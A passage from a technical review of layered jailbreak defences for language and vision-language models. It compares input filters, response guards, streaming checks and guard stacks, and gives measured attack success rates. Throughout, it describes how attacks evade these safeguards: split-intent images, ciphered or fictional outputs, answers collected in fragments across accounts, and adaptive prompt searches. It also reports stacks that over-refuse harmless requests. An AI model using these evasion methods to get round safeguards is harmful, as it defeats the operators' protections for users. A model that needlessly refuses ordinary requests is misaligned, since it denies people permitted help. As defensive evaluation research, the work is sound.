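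ETA intervenes only when both checks find harm, whereas in an ordinary stack either check could block alone. Suppose each check misses 20% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to find harm reduces false alarms to 1% but lets through 36% of attacks. Ding and colleagues chose this rule because it gave the best balance between safety and usefulness, and ETA barely changed the scores on ordinary visual questions. But the rule is a poor fit for split-intent attacks, because if the picture looks harmless, ETA returns the original answer however low that answer's safety score.

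Two more methods for multimodal models are called SafeSteer. *SafeSteer* (2025) shifts a VLM's internal activations towards safer behaviour and uses a small classifier to adapt the shift to the input. *SafeSteer* (2026) applies its defence during decoding.

### Answering again from a description

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) based ECSO on two observations, which they report in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. They gave VLMs harmful written questions, each with a harmless picture that wasn't needed to answer it. Most of the models responded safely only about 20% of the time with the picture, but nearly 100% without it. The models could also recognise harm in an answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B classified 1,000 of its own answers as safe or unsafe with over 95% accuracy, whether or not it could see the image.

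ECSO therefore works in four steps:

1. The VLM answers the request as usual.
2. The VLM receives the image, the request and its own answer, and judges whether the answer is harmful. If not, the user receives it.
3. If the answer is harmful, the VLM writes a description of the image with the user's question in mind.
4. The VLM answers again from the description and the question, without the image and with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

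On MM-SafetyBench images that combined pictures with words, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 48.8% to 86.4%. The paper's table gives the starting average as 32.1%, but its rows average 48.8%, which matches the stated gain. These figures cover eight of the 13 scenarios. Gou and colleagues left the other five out of the main results because even text-only models did badly on them, and ECSO can hardly restore refusals that the language model never learned.

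Removing the image accounts for only part of the improvement. In the test with harmful questions and harmless pictures, ECSO raised the share of harmless responses by 71 percentage points to 91.8%. When Gou and colleagues kept the image alongside the description, the share was still 85.6%. The instruction to be ethical probably explains some of the improvement that remained. Removing the image mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture.

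A caption always leaves something out. Gou and colleagues give the example of a question about the positions of two elephants. The model answered incorrectly when it used a general caption that didn't mention the positions. When it wrote the caption with the question in mind, it included the positions and answered correctly.

When a description omits a harmful detail, the effect depends on what that detail contributes. A FigStep image contains the forbidden request, so if the description leaves out those words, the model no longer receives the request. Omission also helps with a perturbed image, because a description can't reproduce the tiny pixel changes. But the bridge photograph makes an innocent-looking request dangerous. The description "a woman standing on a bridge" omits that she is outside the railing, and the language model may then write the encouraging message. Asking for a description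 relevant to the question may not help, since "Write something to encourage her to jump" doesn't draw attention to the railing. ECSO also writes a description only if it has flagged the first answer as harmful.

ECSO also did little against the optimised attack in Ding and colleagues' comparison, reducing unsafe answers only from 97.5% to 95.0%. All the rates on that test are multiples of 2.5%, so it probably contained about 40 requests, which would mean ECSO stopped just one more of them. Either part of the method could have failed, because the optimised image is still present when the VLM judges its answer, and the harmful text is still in the request when it answers again.

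ECSO's mistakes on harmless requests have fairly minor consequences. Across five VLMs and three sets of ordinary questions, the self-check wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of answers. When this happens, the user gets an answer based on the image description, which is often still correct. Replacing the last two steps with a flat refusal lowered the scores on all three sets.

### Guards that read the response

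A response guard checks the answer with a separate model or a second call to the protected model. If the guard finds harmful content, the system sends a refusal instead. For models that generate images, the operator also needs an image filter.

The main strength of a response guard is that it can recognise dangerous instructions in the answer without decoding the request. An attacker may hide a request in a cipher, a photograph or a long conversation, but usually wants the answer in plain language. In the tests on Vicuna, Self-Examination cut the success rate of AutoDAN from 88% to 4%, even though AutoDAN's readable prompts get past perplexity filters.

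The effect of Self-Examination also depends heavily on the model that does the checking. It lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score only from 6.70 to 6.48, but it lowered Llama 2's from 6.38 to 1.31, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the check often mistaking harmless answers for harmful ones. Llama 2 already refused most of the attacks, so an operator would have given up nearly all of the model's usefulness for a small gain in safety.

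A guard can judge the response alone or together with the prompt. It needs the prompt for some responses, such as "Yes, that amount would be enough," which could be about flour for a cake or a dose of poison. For a VLM, the guard may also need the image, as with the encouraging message to the woman on the bridge.

A guard that reads the prompt as well as the response may flag a good answer because the question sounds harmful, for example when the answer directs a suicidal user to a helpline. It also reads the attacker's words, which may disguise the request or falsely explain why the answer is acceptable. A guard that reads only the response avoids most of this influence, though the attacker can still try to make the protected model write something that misleads the guard. An operator could run the guard both ways and compare the verdicts, but this requires a second check.

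### Checking during or after the answer

A guard that waits for the complete answer has the most information, but it delays the reply. A 500-token answer takes ten seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second. Most chatbots display text as the model generates it, so the operator would have to hide the answer for those ten seconds or risk withdrawing it after the user has read or copied it.

Streaming checks examine the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do for text. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes two ways to do this inside the model. ShieldHead (2025) adds a small component that gives each candidate token a safety score and removes the riskiest ones, so it both checks and steers. TrajGuard tracks how the model's hidden states change during the answer and intervenes when they indicate growing risk. It needs no extra safety model or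 fine-tuning, but like a probe, it depends on the protected model's hidden states.

There may be little to detect early in an answer, because a chemistry lesson and instructions for a poison can start with the same definitions. A guard that stops an answer at that point would also block the lesson. Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a guard checks an answer 50 times, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will interrupt 4.9% of harmless answers when the errors are independent. In practice the figure should be lower, because successive checks cover nearly the same text and tend to make the same mistakes.

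### What the output can hide

An attacker who knows about the response guard can also ask for the answer in a disguised form, such as a cipher, a rarely used language or a computer program that prints the dangerous text. A guard that can't decode the answer has the same problem as an input filter facing a coded request. One defence is to recover the hidden text before running the guard on it. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) studies defences of this kind against encoded attacks on VLMs.

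Self-Examination can miss harmful output that is framed as fiction. DeepInception still succeeded 88% of the time against this defence on Vicuna, perhaps because the model classified the output as just a story.

An attacker can also collect a dangerous answer in fragments. Each fragment may be harmless by itself, such as the properties of one chemical or one short function of a program, and become dangerous only when the attacker combines it with the others. A guard needs the whole conversation to detect this, and even that won't help if the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts.

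Borderline content, such as security lessons, medical advice and crime novels, contains much of the same material as harmful answers, and reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line. Chen and colleagues note that current evaluators can recognise an answer that violates the rules but often can't tell whether it would help anyone cause harm. They describe BABYBLUE, a framework by Mei and colleagues that addresses this in stages. A classifier first sets aside answers that look harmless. Other evaluators then check whether each remaining answer is coherent and fits the request, whether its instructions would work, whether its facts are right and whether its language is toxic.

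These distinctions matter more for measuring attacks than for blocking them, since an operator loses little if a guard blocks a recipe for a bomb that wouldn't explode. Measured attack success can also be too low if the same model serves as guard and grader. Ghosal and colleagues graded their text jailbreaks with Llama Guard 3. If an operator also used that model, with the same settings, to check responses, the guard would block every answer the grader would classify as harmful. Measured attack success would then be close to zero, however many harmful answers the guard missed. A test of a response guard therefore needs a different grader, and preferably people to read a sample of the answers that got through.

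## Whether the layers fail on the same attacks

The case for combining layers depends on the layers failing on different attacks, and much of the advice to stack defences assumes they do. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found no earlier study that measured this for any pair of language-model safeguards, so they measured it for seven.

For two layers that receive the same input, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that get past each. The share that gets past both is exactly

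$$\mathrm{ASR}_{12}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is zero when the failures are independent, positive when the layers tend to fail together, and negative when one tends to hold where the other fails.

Suppose one layer misses 20% of attacks and the other misses 30%. If their failures are independent, both layers miss 6% of attacks. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 15%, so adding the weaker layer lowers the miss rate by only about 5 percentage points instead of 14. The highest correlation these rates allow is about 0.76, which occurs when the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses. The stack then misses 20%, the same as the stronger layer alone.

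### Three quantities that testers can confuse

The formula applies to layers that see the same prompt. An adaptive attacker, however, writes a different prompt for each defence, and a test that attacks each defence separately measures something else. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities:

- **Shared vulnerability:** how often an attacker can obtain the same harmful request past each defence, using a separate prompt for each.
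- **Joint failure:** how often one prompt gets past both defences. This is the quantity in the formula.
- **Success against the stack:** how often an attacker succeeds when attacking the assembled system. This is what a developer most needs to know.

Suppose an attacker tests a perplexity filter and a guard classifier with ten harmful requests. For each request, the attacker finds a fluent prompt that passes the filter and a gibberish prompt that passes the guard. Each layer can be bypassed on every request, so shared vulnerability is 100%. But if the guard catches every fluent prompt and the filter catches every gibberish one, none of the 20 prompts passes both layers, so joint failure on them is zero.

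Neither figure measures how the layers would perform together. The attacker could look for fluent prompts that also mislead the guard, and might find them for all ten requests or for none.

Layers can also affect each other, so adding one can make the stack fail on a request that was safe with the guard alone. Suppose a guard passes a scrambled request because it can't read the text. If the model can't read it either, no harm results. But if the developer adds a layer that corrects spelling before the prompt reaches the model, the model may understand the request and answer it.

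### Seven safeguards against an adaptive attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an open model with weak safety training, and repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses much more readily. Both models date from 2023. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, each sent as a single text message, and ran each attack three times with different random seeds.

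Two safeguards examine the surface of the prompt. One is a perplexity filter that scores short windows of text, and the other is a statistic that flags unusual tokens without using a model. Two more are probes on the protected model's hidden states, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. A guard classifier with eight billion parameters checks both the prompt and the answer. The remaining two are a system prompt that encourages refusals and a version of SmoothLLM that uses four altered copies of the prompt. For the filter, the token statistic and the probes, Alotaibi and Ahmed chose thresholds meant to block 1% of a separate set of 805 ordinary instructions.

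Nearly all of these safeguards belong to the perception layer. The guard's check on answers belongs to the generation layer, and none of the seven changes the model's weights. The study therefore measures how much individual safeguards overlap, but it is weaker evidence about overlap between the three layers that Chen and colleagues propose.

The main attack adds fluent framing sentences to a request and searches for a combination that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing. It adapts to each safeguard by preferring prompts that the safeguard lets through. The table shows the results on Vicuna, along with the share of harmless requests that went unanswered. These harmless requests are counterparts to the harmful ones and come from JailbreakBench.

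| Safeguard | Attack success | Harmless counterparts refused | OR-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| SmoothLLM | 65% | 20% | 31% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 8% | 16% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 26% | 25% |
| Token statistic | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 15% | 17% |
| Refusal-encouraging prompt | 75% | 39% | 86% |

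Only the guard greatly reduced attack success. SmoothLLM reduced it a little, and the other five safeguards left it within the margin of error of the undefended rate. Each search against a safeguard started from prompts developed against the bare model and improved them further, so it had more chances to succeed than the search against the bare model. The two figures of 75% therefore don't mean that those safeguards helped the attacker.

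Some of the ineffective safeguards had worked well on easier tests. The perplexity filter blocked all 100 prompts with an optimised suffix but none of the 100 fluent ones. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 unmodified harmful requests, but the attack moved every prompt's score into the range it classifies as harmless.

### Agreement without any defence

Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which requests the attack got past each safeguard and calculated the correlation between each pair of safeguards. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs that did not include the guard. By themselves, these figures would suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

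However, two runs of the attack against the undefended model had an average correlation of 0.62. With a success rate of 74% in each run, the formula implies that both runs succeed on about 67% of requests, compared with 55% if their successes were independent. Two defences that had no effect would therefore also be highly correlated.

Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a correlation above 0.62, and none exceeded it by more than 0.026. The three comparisons used to calculate the 0.62 figure differed from one another by up to 0.094, so the experiment could not distinguish any pair of safeguards from two runs without a defence.

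The agreement probably arises because some harmful requests succeed more easily than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by its success rate against the bare model. Adjusting for this reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. In a statistical model that estimated a separate difficulty for every request, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation.

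These controls help explain the overlap, but the overlap is still harmful. Its cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the overlap comes from requests that the protected model readily answers, replacing one detector with another may not help much, but better safety training might.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the safeguards to fail together because they all surround the same model. Their experiment can't settle this. A direct test would vary the model's safety training while keeping the safeguards fixed.

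The six pairs that included the guard had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. These low values mostly reflect how few attacks got past the guard, which left few failures to compare, so they are weak evidence that the guard complements the other safeguards.

### How much the grader can distort the results

All of these correlations depend on a grader's decisions about which answers were harmful. The main grader, a language model that scored answers against written criteria, gave a different verdict in 4.7% of cases when Alotaibi and Ahmed sent it the same prompt twice. They therefore had it grade every answer five times and used the majority verdict. In one of the three runs, two separate batches of verdicts on the same answers had a correlation of 0.93, far above the 0.62 between attacks on the bare model, so most of the variation came from the attack, not the grader.

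The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second model judged 167 of those harmful. Counting the grader's refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points for the safeguards that let most attacks through.

An automated grader's verdicts can be consistent but wrong. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers without seeing the automated verdicts. Most were difficult cases on which the grader had given conflicting verdicts or declined to give one. The researcher judged 494 of the 618 answers harmful, while the automated graders had judged 402 harmful. Even in a sample of 80 answers on which all five automated verdicts agreed, the researcher agreed with the grader on only 79%.

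Using the human labels where they were available raised attack success by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard. With those labels, none of the 15 pairs had a higher correlation than the undefended runs had with each other. Errors of this size can't explain the guard's reduction from 74% to 3%, but they make small differences among the other safeguards unreliable. The human labels also have a weakness, because they all came from one of the study's authors.

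Other studies found errors in the opposite direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 agreed with the consensus of human raters on 95% of 97 answers, and that in all five disagreements it had called a safe answer harmful. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test set of multi-turn jailbreaks, also found that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT-based grader made fewer such mistakes but agreed poorly with people on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3. A correction estimated on one model's answers may therefore be wrong for another's.

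Adding more graders helps less than one might expect, because their mistakes also overlap. If k graders have an average error correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent graders they are worth:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models on a task unrelated to jailbreaks. By this formula, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The correlation among jailbreak graders may be higher or lower, but a panel of similar models can clearly share a mistake that a majority vote will not remove.

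### Sending one prompt to every safeguard

To test whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from their searches against the seven safeguards and the undefended model. They tested every safeguard on every prompt. They also ran the prompts through the undefended model, which proved essential for interpreting the results.

The perplexity filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.00 because neither blocked any prompts at its chosen threshold and both returned the undefended model's answers. Without comparing them to the undefended model, a tester might have concluded that they had identical blind spots. The token statistic blocked seven prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard 786.

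The token statistic is the only member that uses no neural network, so it might have been the most likely to catch what the others missed. But it hardly ever blocks anything, so the study can't show whether adding a different kind of safeguard helps. The joint-failure results also come from only one of the three runs.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks fail together in a related setting, where they decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action. Of 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, a set of written rules missed 13.4% and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently.

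Two judge models performed much worse as a pair. Each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The formula for two layers gives a correlation of about 0.43. The rules look for patterns in the text and don't use model output, which may be why their mistakes overlapped less with a judge's.

Yang found no sign that the rules and the judges failed together, but could not show that they failed independently. The actions were fixed examples, so no attacker adapted to the checks. Someone who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that matched none of them, then focus on misleading the judge. The result supports trying to combine different mechanisms, but it does not show that the combination would withstand a determined attacker.

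### Attacking the assembled stack

Researchers encountered this problem before language models became widespread. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations of defences against inputs with small changes designed to fool a neural network. An adaptive attacker defeated all three without distorting the inputs much. McKenzie and colleagues (2026) likewise defeated a pipeline of language-model safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence.

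Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their assembled stack directly and compared the result with a prediction from the separate tests. The prediction counts a request as vulnerable if attacks using it succeeded against every member alone. The guard would have hidden most differences, so they also tested the stack without it, as well as four pairs.

| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted from the parts | Measured | Best member alone |
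|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Perplexity filter and token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-encouraging prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token statistic and SmoothLLM | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The six safeguards together did only somewhat better than the best one alone, reducing attack success from 65% to 57%. If their failures were independent, the combined rate would have been about 14%, the product of their individual rates. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

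The prediction from the members' individual results was also too optimistic for the six-member stack and for every pair. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the members, but the randomness of the attack could account for much of it. Their prediction counts a request as a successful attack only if a separate search succeeds against each member, so a single search that fails by chance excludes the request.

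The same calculation would predict about 67% for two searches against the bare model, although a single search succeeds 74% of the time. That 7-point gap arises with no defences to interact, so the gaps of 7 to 9 points for the four pairs are not good evidence of interactions. They still show that a developer can't safely predict a stack's performance by combining separate test results.

An earlier version of the study reached a very different result. Alotaibi, Ahmed and two co-authors attacked a stack of six safeguards without the guard and found no successful prompt, although the separate tests had predicted an attack success rate of 19%. The later version uses different thresholds and a corrected method for generating the random searches, among other changes. It isn't clear which change mattered most, but the contrast shows why a report of zero successes should describe the search, since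 failing to find a successful prompt doesn't prove that none exists.

Interactions are easier to show in the results for harmless requests, because these involved no search for better prompts. For 60% of the harmless counterparts, at least one of the seven safeguards failed to answer when tested separately. If the safeguards had refused independently of each other, this figure would have been 81%, so they tended to refuse the same requests. But the assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone.

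This probably happens because some safeguards change what the others receive. The refusal-encouraging prompt alters the model's instructions, and SmoothLLM alters the user's text and combines several answers. Together they can cause a refusal that neither would cause alone. On OR-Bench, the stack refused 398 of 400 requests.

For a developer facing this attack, the guard alone would be a much better choice than all seven safeguards together. It let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of the harmless counterparts. Adding the other six safeguards changed attack success to 2%, a difference too small for the experiment to detect, and more than tripled the refusals of harmless counterparts.

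### A different attacker

The case for relying on the guard is weaker for a second attack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, in which another language model read the protected model's replies and rewrote its request accordingly. This attack tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first attack. It succeeded 22% of the time against undefended Vicuna and 19% of the time against the guard, whereas the first attack succeeded against the guard 3% of the time.

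Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts still failed against the guard. But 78% had failed without any defence, so the guard gave little measurable protection against this attacker. They suggest that the guard detected the original attack's elaborate framing, while the rewritten requests looked harmless. An attacker who tried both methods would have succeeded in 64 of 300 attempts (21%) against the guard.

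By contrast, the refusal-encouraging prompt was useless against the framing attack but cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 22% to 7%. This suggests that safeguards can complement each other by stopping different kinds of attack, even when their overlap on any single kind shows no such benefit. But the results for the rewriting attack cover only individual safeguards, so they don't show how well a combination would work. Adding the prompt would also lead the model to refuse many harmless requests.

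The correlations from the rewriting attack supported the earlier conclusion. Two runs against the bare model had an average correlation of 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs without the guard exceeded it, by 0.03. Changing the attack greatly changed how strong individual safeguards appeared, but it still gave no evidence that particular pairs shared a special weakness.

### A model with stronger safety training

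The framing attack succeeded only 15% of the time against undefended Llama 2. Comparing the two models gives some indication of what the parameter layer can contribute, although they differ in more than their safety training. Llama 2 was also too cautious, refusing half of the harmless counterparts before Alotaibi and Ahmed added any safeguard.

With all seven safeguards in place, none of 300 attacks on Llama 2 succeeded, but the stack also refused all 500 harmless requests in the tests. Without the guard, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 1.3% expected from testing the safeguards separately. The best of the remaining six, the refusal-encouraging prompt, allowed 5.3% by itself, so combining the six gave no measurable improvement over using that prompt alone.

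Block rates were also misleading on this model. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so the outcomes with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.97. To find out what a safeguard adds, a tester has to check how many of the blocked attacks would otherwise have worked.

SmoothLLM may even have made some attacks more successful. When Alotaibi and Ahmed searched for prompts that could defeat it on Llama 2, attack success rose to 50%. Much of the increase came from the prompts, which also worked 42% of the time against the undefended model. The original figure of 15% therefore underestimated how often this kind of attack could succeed without a defence.

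With SmoothLLM, 53% of the prompts got through, compared with 42% of the same prompts without it. This difference could be due to chance, but SmoothLLM's majority vote does let through an attack that works on most of the altered copies, even if the model would have refused the original.

The agreement between attacks was much less stable on Llama 2. Three comparisons between runs on the undefended model gave correlations of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. Each run had only about 15 successes, so a few requests could change the result considerably. After the first two runs, no pair of safeguards exceeded the correlation between undefended attacks. After the third run, eight of the 21 pairs exceeded the average undefended correlation.

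This makes stronger systems harder to test. The safeguards that developers most want to use rarely fail, so developers need much larger tests to tell whether those failures overlap. Even if all 300 failed attacks on the Llama 2 stack had been independent trials, a true success rate of 1% would produce no successes about 5% of the time.

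## What combined layers gain and cost against text attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed combined several safeguards, but this added little protection against an attacker who adapted to them. Combinations do much better against prepared attacks, though a developer also has to consider their drawbacks. In their review of text guardrails, Wang and colleagues measure security (how many attacks a guardrail stops), efficiency (the delay and graphics memory it adds) and utility (how well the system still serves ordinary users). Luo and Han apply the same three measures to combinations of defences in a framework called CASCADE, which they test only on text.

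### How Luo and Han chose their combinations

Fifteen defences allow more than 32,000 combinations, so Luo and Han narrowed the field in four steps.

Nineteen attacks were first tried on six undefended models. Attacks of the same type got the same number of queries per request, from 5 for simple templates to 80 for attacks written by a language model. Five attacks were kept. Adaptive combines a template with an optimised suffix and, despite its name, does not adjust to the defence. DSN uses only optimised suffixes. Refusal Suppression restricts the style of the answer to make refusing harder. SequentialBreak hides the request in a series of other tasks, and ReNeLLM uses a second language model to reword and disguise it.

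The second step removed the defences that damaged ordinary answers most. Luo and Han measured this with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a system's answers to everyday instructions with those of a reference model. At each stage, they kept the four best single defences and the four best combinations of each size. This step eliminated SmoothLLM. It also eliminated OpenAI's moderation service as an output guard, which lowered utility by 16.6%.

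They then ran the remaining defences against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Finally, they combined the preferred defences from different stages and repeated both tests. Their summary figure for security is the average relative reduction in attack success,

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_a-\mathrm{ASR}'_a}{\mathrm{ASR}_a},$$

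where A is the set of attacks, and ASR and ASR′ are the any-of-N success rates before and after adding the defence.

The table shows some of the single defences. Prompt Guard 2 is a very small classifier from Meta, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard is a much larger one from OpenAI. The self-reminder is text added to the prompt that tells the model to answer responsibly.

| Defence | Stage | Reduction in attack success | Change in utility |
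|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Input guard | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Input guard | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard | Input guard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Perplexity filter | Input guard | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Self-reminder | Input modification | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Output guard | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| WildGuard | Output guard | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| GuardReasoner | Output guard | 67.2% | −8.3% |

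### Three recommended stacks

Luo and Han recommend one stack for each of three priorities. Delay is the change in the average time Llama 3 8B took to answer ordinary instructions, and size is the total number of parameters in the defences.

| Priority | Defences | Reduction in attack success | Change in utility | Delay | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on the input, self-reminder, then Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on the output | 97.4% | −9.2% | +2.16 s | 43.1 billion |
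| Utility | Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on the input, then Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the output | 94.6% | −7.8% | +0.48 s | 35.1 billion |
| Efficiency | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the input | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 s | 7.1 billion |

The utility stack leaves about 5% of the original attack success, compared with 20% for WildGuard, the best single defence, and does less damage to ordinary answers. This is good evidence that a developer facing these five attacks should combine guards. The security stack reduced the success rate of every attack from at least 91% of requests to at most 7% on both models.

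The smallest stack is worse than the utility stack at keeping ordinary answers useful, so its only advantages are speed and memory. It adds no measurable delay, presumably because a blocked request needs no answer. In the security stack, replacing GPT-OSS-Safeguard with WildGuard as an input guard raised the reduction from 97.4% to 98.2%, but also raised the loss of utility from 9.2% to 14.3%.

Luo and Han measured attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but utility on Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Each row of the table combines figures from different models, so it doesn't show the trade-off between attack success and utility for any particular system.

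### Do the guards miss the same attacks?

In the published results, the input guard Prompt Guard 2 alone leaves 46.0% of the original attack success, and WildGuard, another input guard, leaves 20.1%. If the two failed independently, using both would leave about 9%. Together they leave 13.3%, so this rough check suggests that they tend to miss some of the same attacks.

But these are averages over very different attacks. The next table gives the attack success rates, averaged over Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

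| Attack | No defence | Prompt Guard 2 | WildGuard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DSN | 93.5% | 65.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Refusal Suppression | 93% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| SequentialBreak | 100% | 58% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 93% | 95% | 66% | 50% |

Prompt Guard 2 does nothing against ReNeLLM, which is also the attack WildGuard handles worst. Multiplying the two overall averages does not account for this overlap. Multiplying the shares for each attack and model before averaging predicts that independent layers would leave 17.8% of attacks. The observed 13.3% is below this prediction but above the one from the overall averages, so whether the pair does better or worse than independent layers depends on which calculation is used.

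Neither calculation is conclusive, because both count a request as broken if any of many attempts succeeds. One attempt may get past Prompt Guard 2 and a different one past WildGuard, so the request counts as broken for each guard alone, but the pair fails only if a single attempt passes both. The attack success rate against the pair can therefore be lower than the product of the separate rates, even when the guards' failures on individual prompts are independent.

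The Adaptive attack avoids this problem because Luo and Han sent the same prompt 15 times for each request and also report the average success rate of a single attempt. On undefended Vicuna, 83.3% of attempts succeeded. That fell to 6.2% with WildGuard checking the answers and 2.9% with GuardReasoner. If the two guards failed independently, about 0.2% of attempts would succeed with both in place. The measured rate was 2.7%, so WildGuard missed nearly everything that GuardReasoner missed. WildGuard worked better in combination with Llama Guard 3. The success rate was 1.5% with Llama Guard 3 alone and 0.7% with both, which is still several times the rate expected if they failed independently.

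Errors by the grader could explain part of this overlap. If the grader labels a harmless answer harmful, two good guards will both let it through and appear to have failed. Luo and Han's grader agreed with human labels 82% of the time on undefended systems and 90% on defended ones, in a sample that deliberately included some doubtful cases. When only 3% of attempts appear to get through, such errors could account for many of them.

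Adding output guards to input guards also helped against ReNeLLM but not against SequentialBreak. With only the utility stack's two input guards, SequentialBreak succeeded on 19% of requests to Vicuna, and with the two output guards added, it succeeded on 20%. ReNeLLM succeeded on 48% of requests with the input guards alone, 11% with the output guards alone, and 4% with the full stack.

A weak defence such as the self-reminder can still be worth adding. With the self-reminder alone, SequentialBreak still succeeded on 96% of requests to Vicuna within 36 queries. But the self-reminder lowered the success rate of a single run through the attack's three variants from 52% to 31%, a drop that is not visible in the 96% figure. When Luo and Han added it to the utility stack, SequentialBreak's success rate fell from 20% to 9%.

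Small differences between the stacks are less reliable. The two input guards blocked every Adaptive prompt when tested alone, but the attack succeeded on 3% of requests when two output guards were added. Adding guards that can only block cannot let more attacks through, so the runs must have differed in some other way.

### The same stacks on newer models

Luo and Han repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two small models from 2026, with reasoning switched off. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, 13.5% of which overlapped with the earlier set. They also sent 250 harmless requests from XSTest and counted how many the system rejected. Without the added defences, neither model rejected any of these.

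| Model and stack | Reduction in attack success | Success of the best remaining attack | Change in utility | XSTest requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, security | 100.0% | 0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, utility | 92.3% | 1.0% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, efficiency | 90.4% | 21.5% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, security | 96.3% | 16.5% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, utility | 96.1% | 13.0% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
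| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, efficiency | 84.8% | 57.0% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

Two stacks can have similar average reductions but differ greatly in safety. On GPT-5.4-mini, the average reduction was 92.3% for the utility stack and 90.4% for the efficiency stack, but ReNeLLM succeeded on 43 of the 200 requests against the efficiency stack and none against the utility stack. DSN is the main reason the utility stack's average isn't higher. It worked on only four requests without a defence and still worked on one with the stack, which a relative average counts as a quarter of its original success. An attacker would use ReNeLLM against the efficiency stack, so the success rate of the best remaining attack is more useful than the average.

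The stacks also rank differently on the two measures of utility. The efficiency stack rejected the fewest XSTest requests but reduced AlpacaEval performance the most. Luo and Han describe the rejected XSTest requests as extreme boundary cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card. That may be right, but the security stack still rejected about one in thirteen requests that both models had accepted before.

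### Why these results look better than those of adaptive tests

Luo and Han selected five existing attacks for their success on undefended models. They acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. The test on newer models changed the requests and the models but kept the same five attacks, so it gives no evidence about an attacker who studies the combined layers. Prompt Guard 2 blocked every prompt from two of the attacks, quite possibly because it had learned to recognise templates of that kind, so a new wording might get past it.

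Luo and Han's recommended stacks also contain better defences than Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment. Each stack has at least two guard classifiers, while only one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards was a guard classifier, and it provided nearly all the protection. The choice of defences may therefore explain some of the gap between the two studies, but nobody has run an adaptive attack on Luo and Han's stacks to find out how much.

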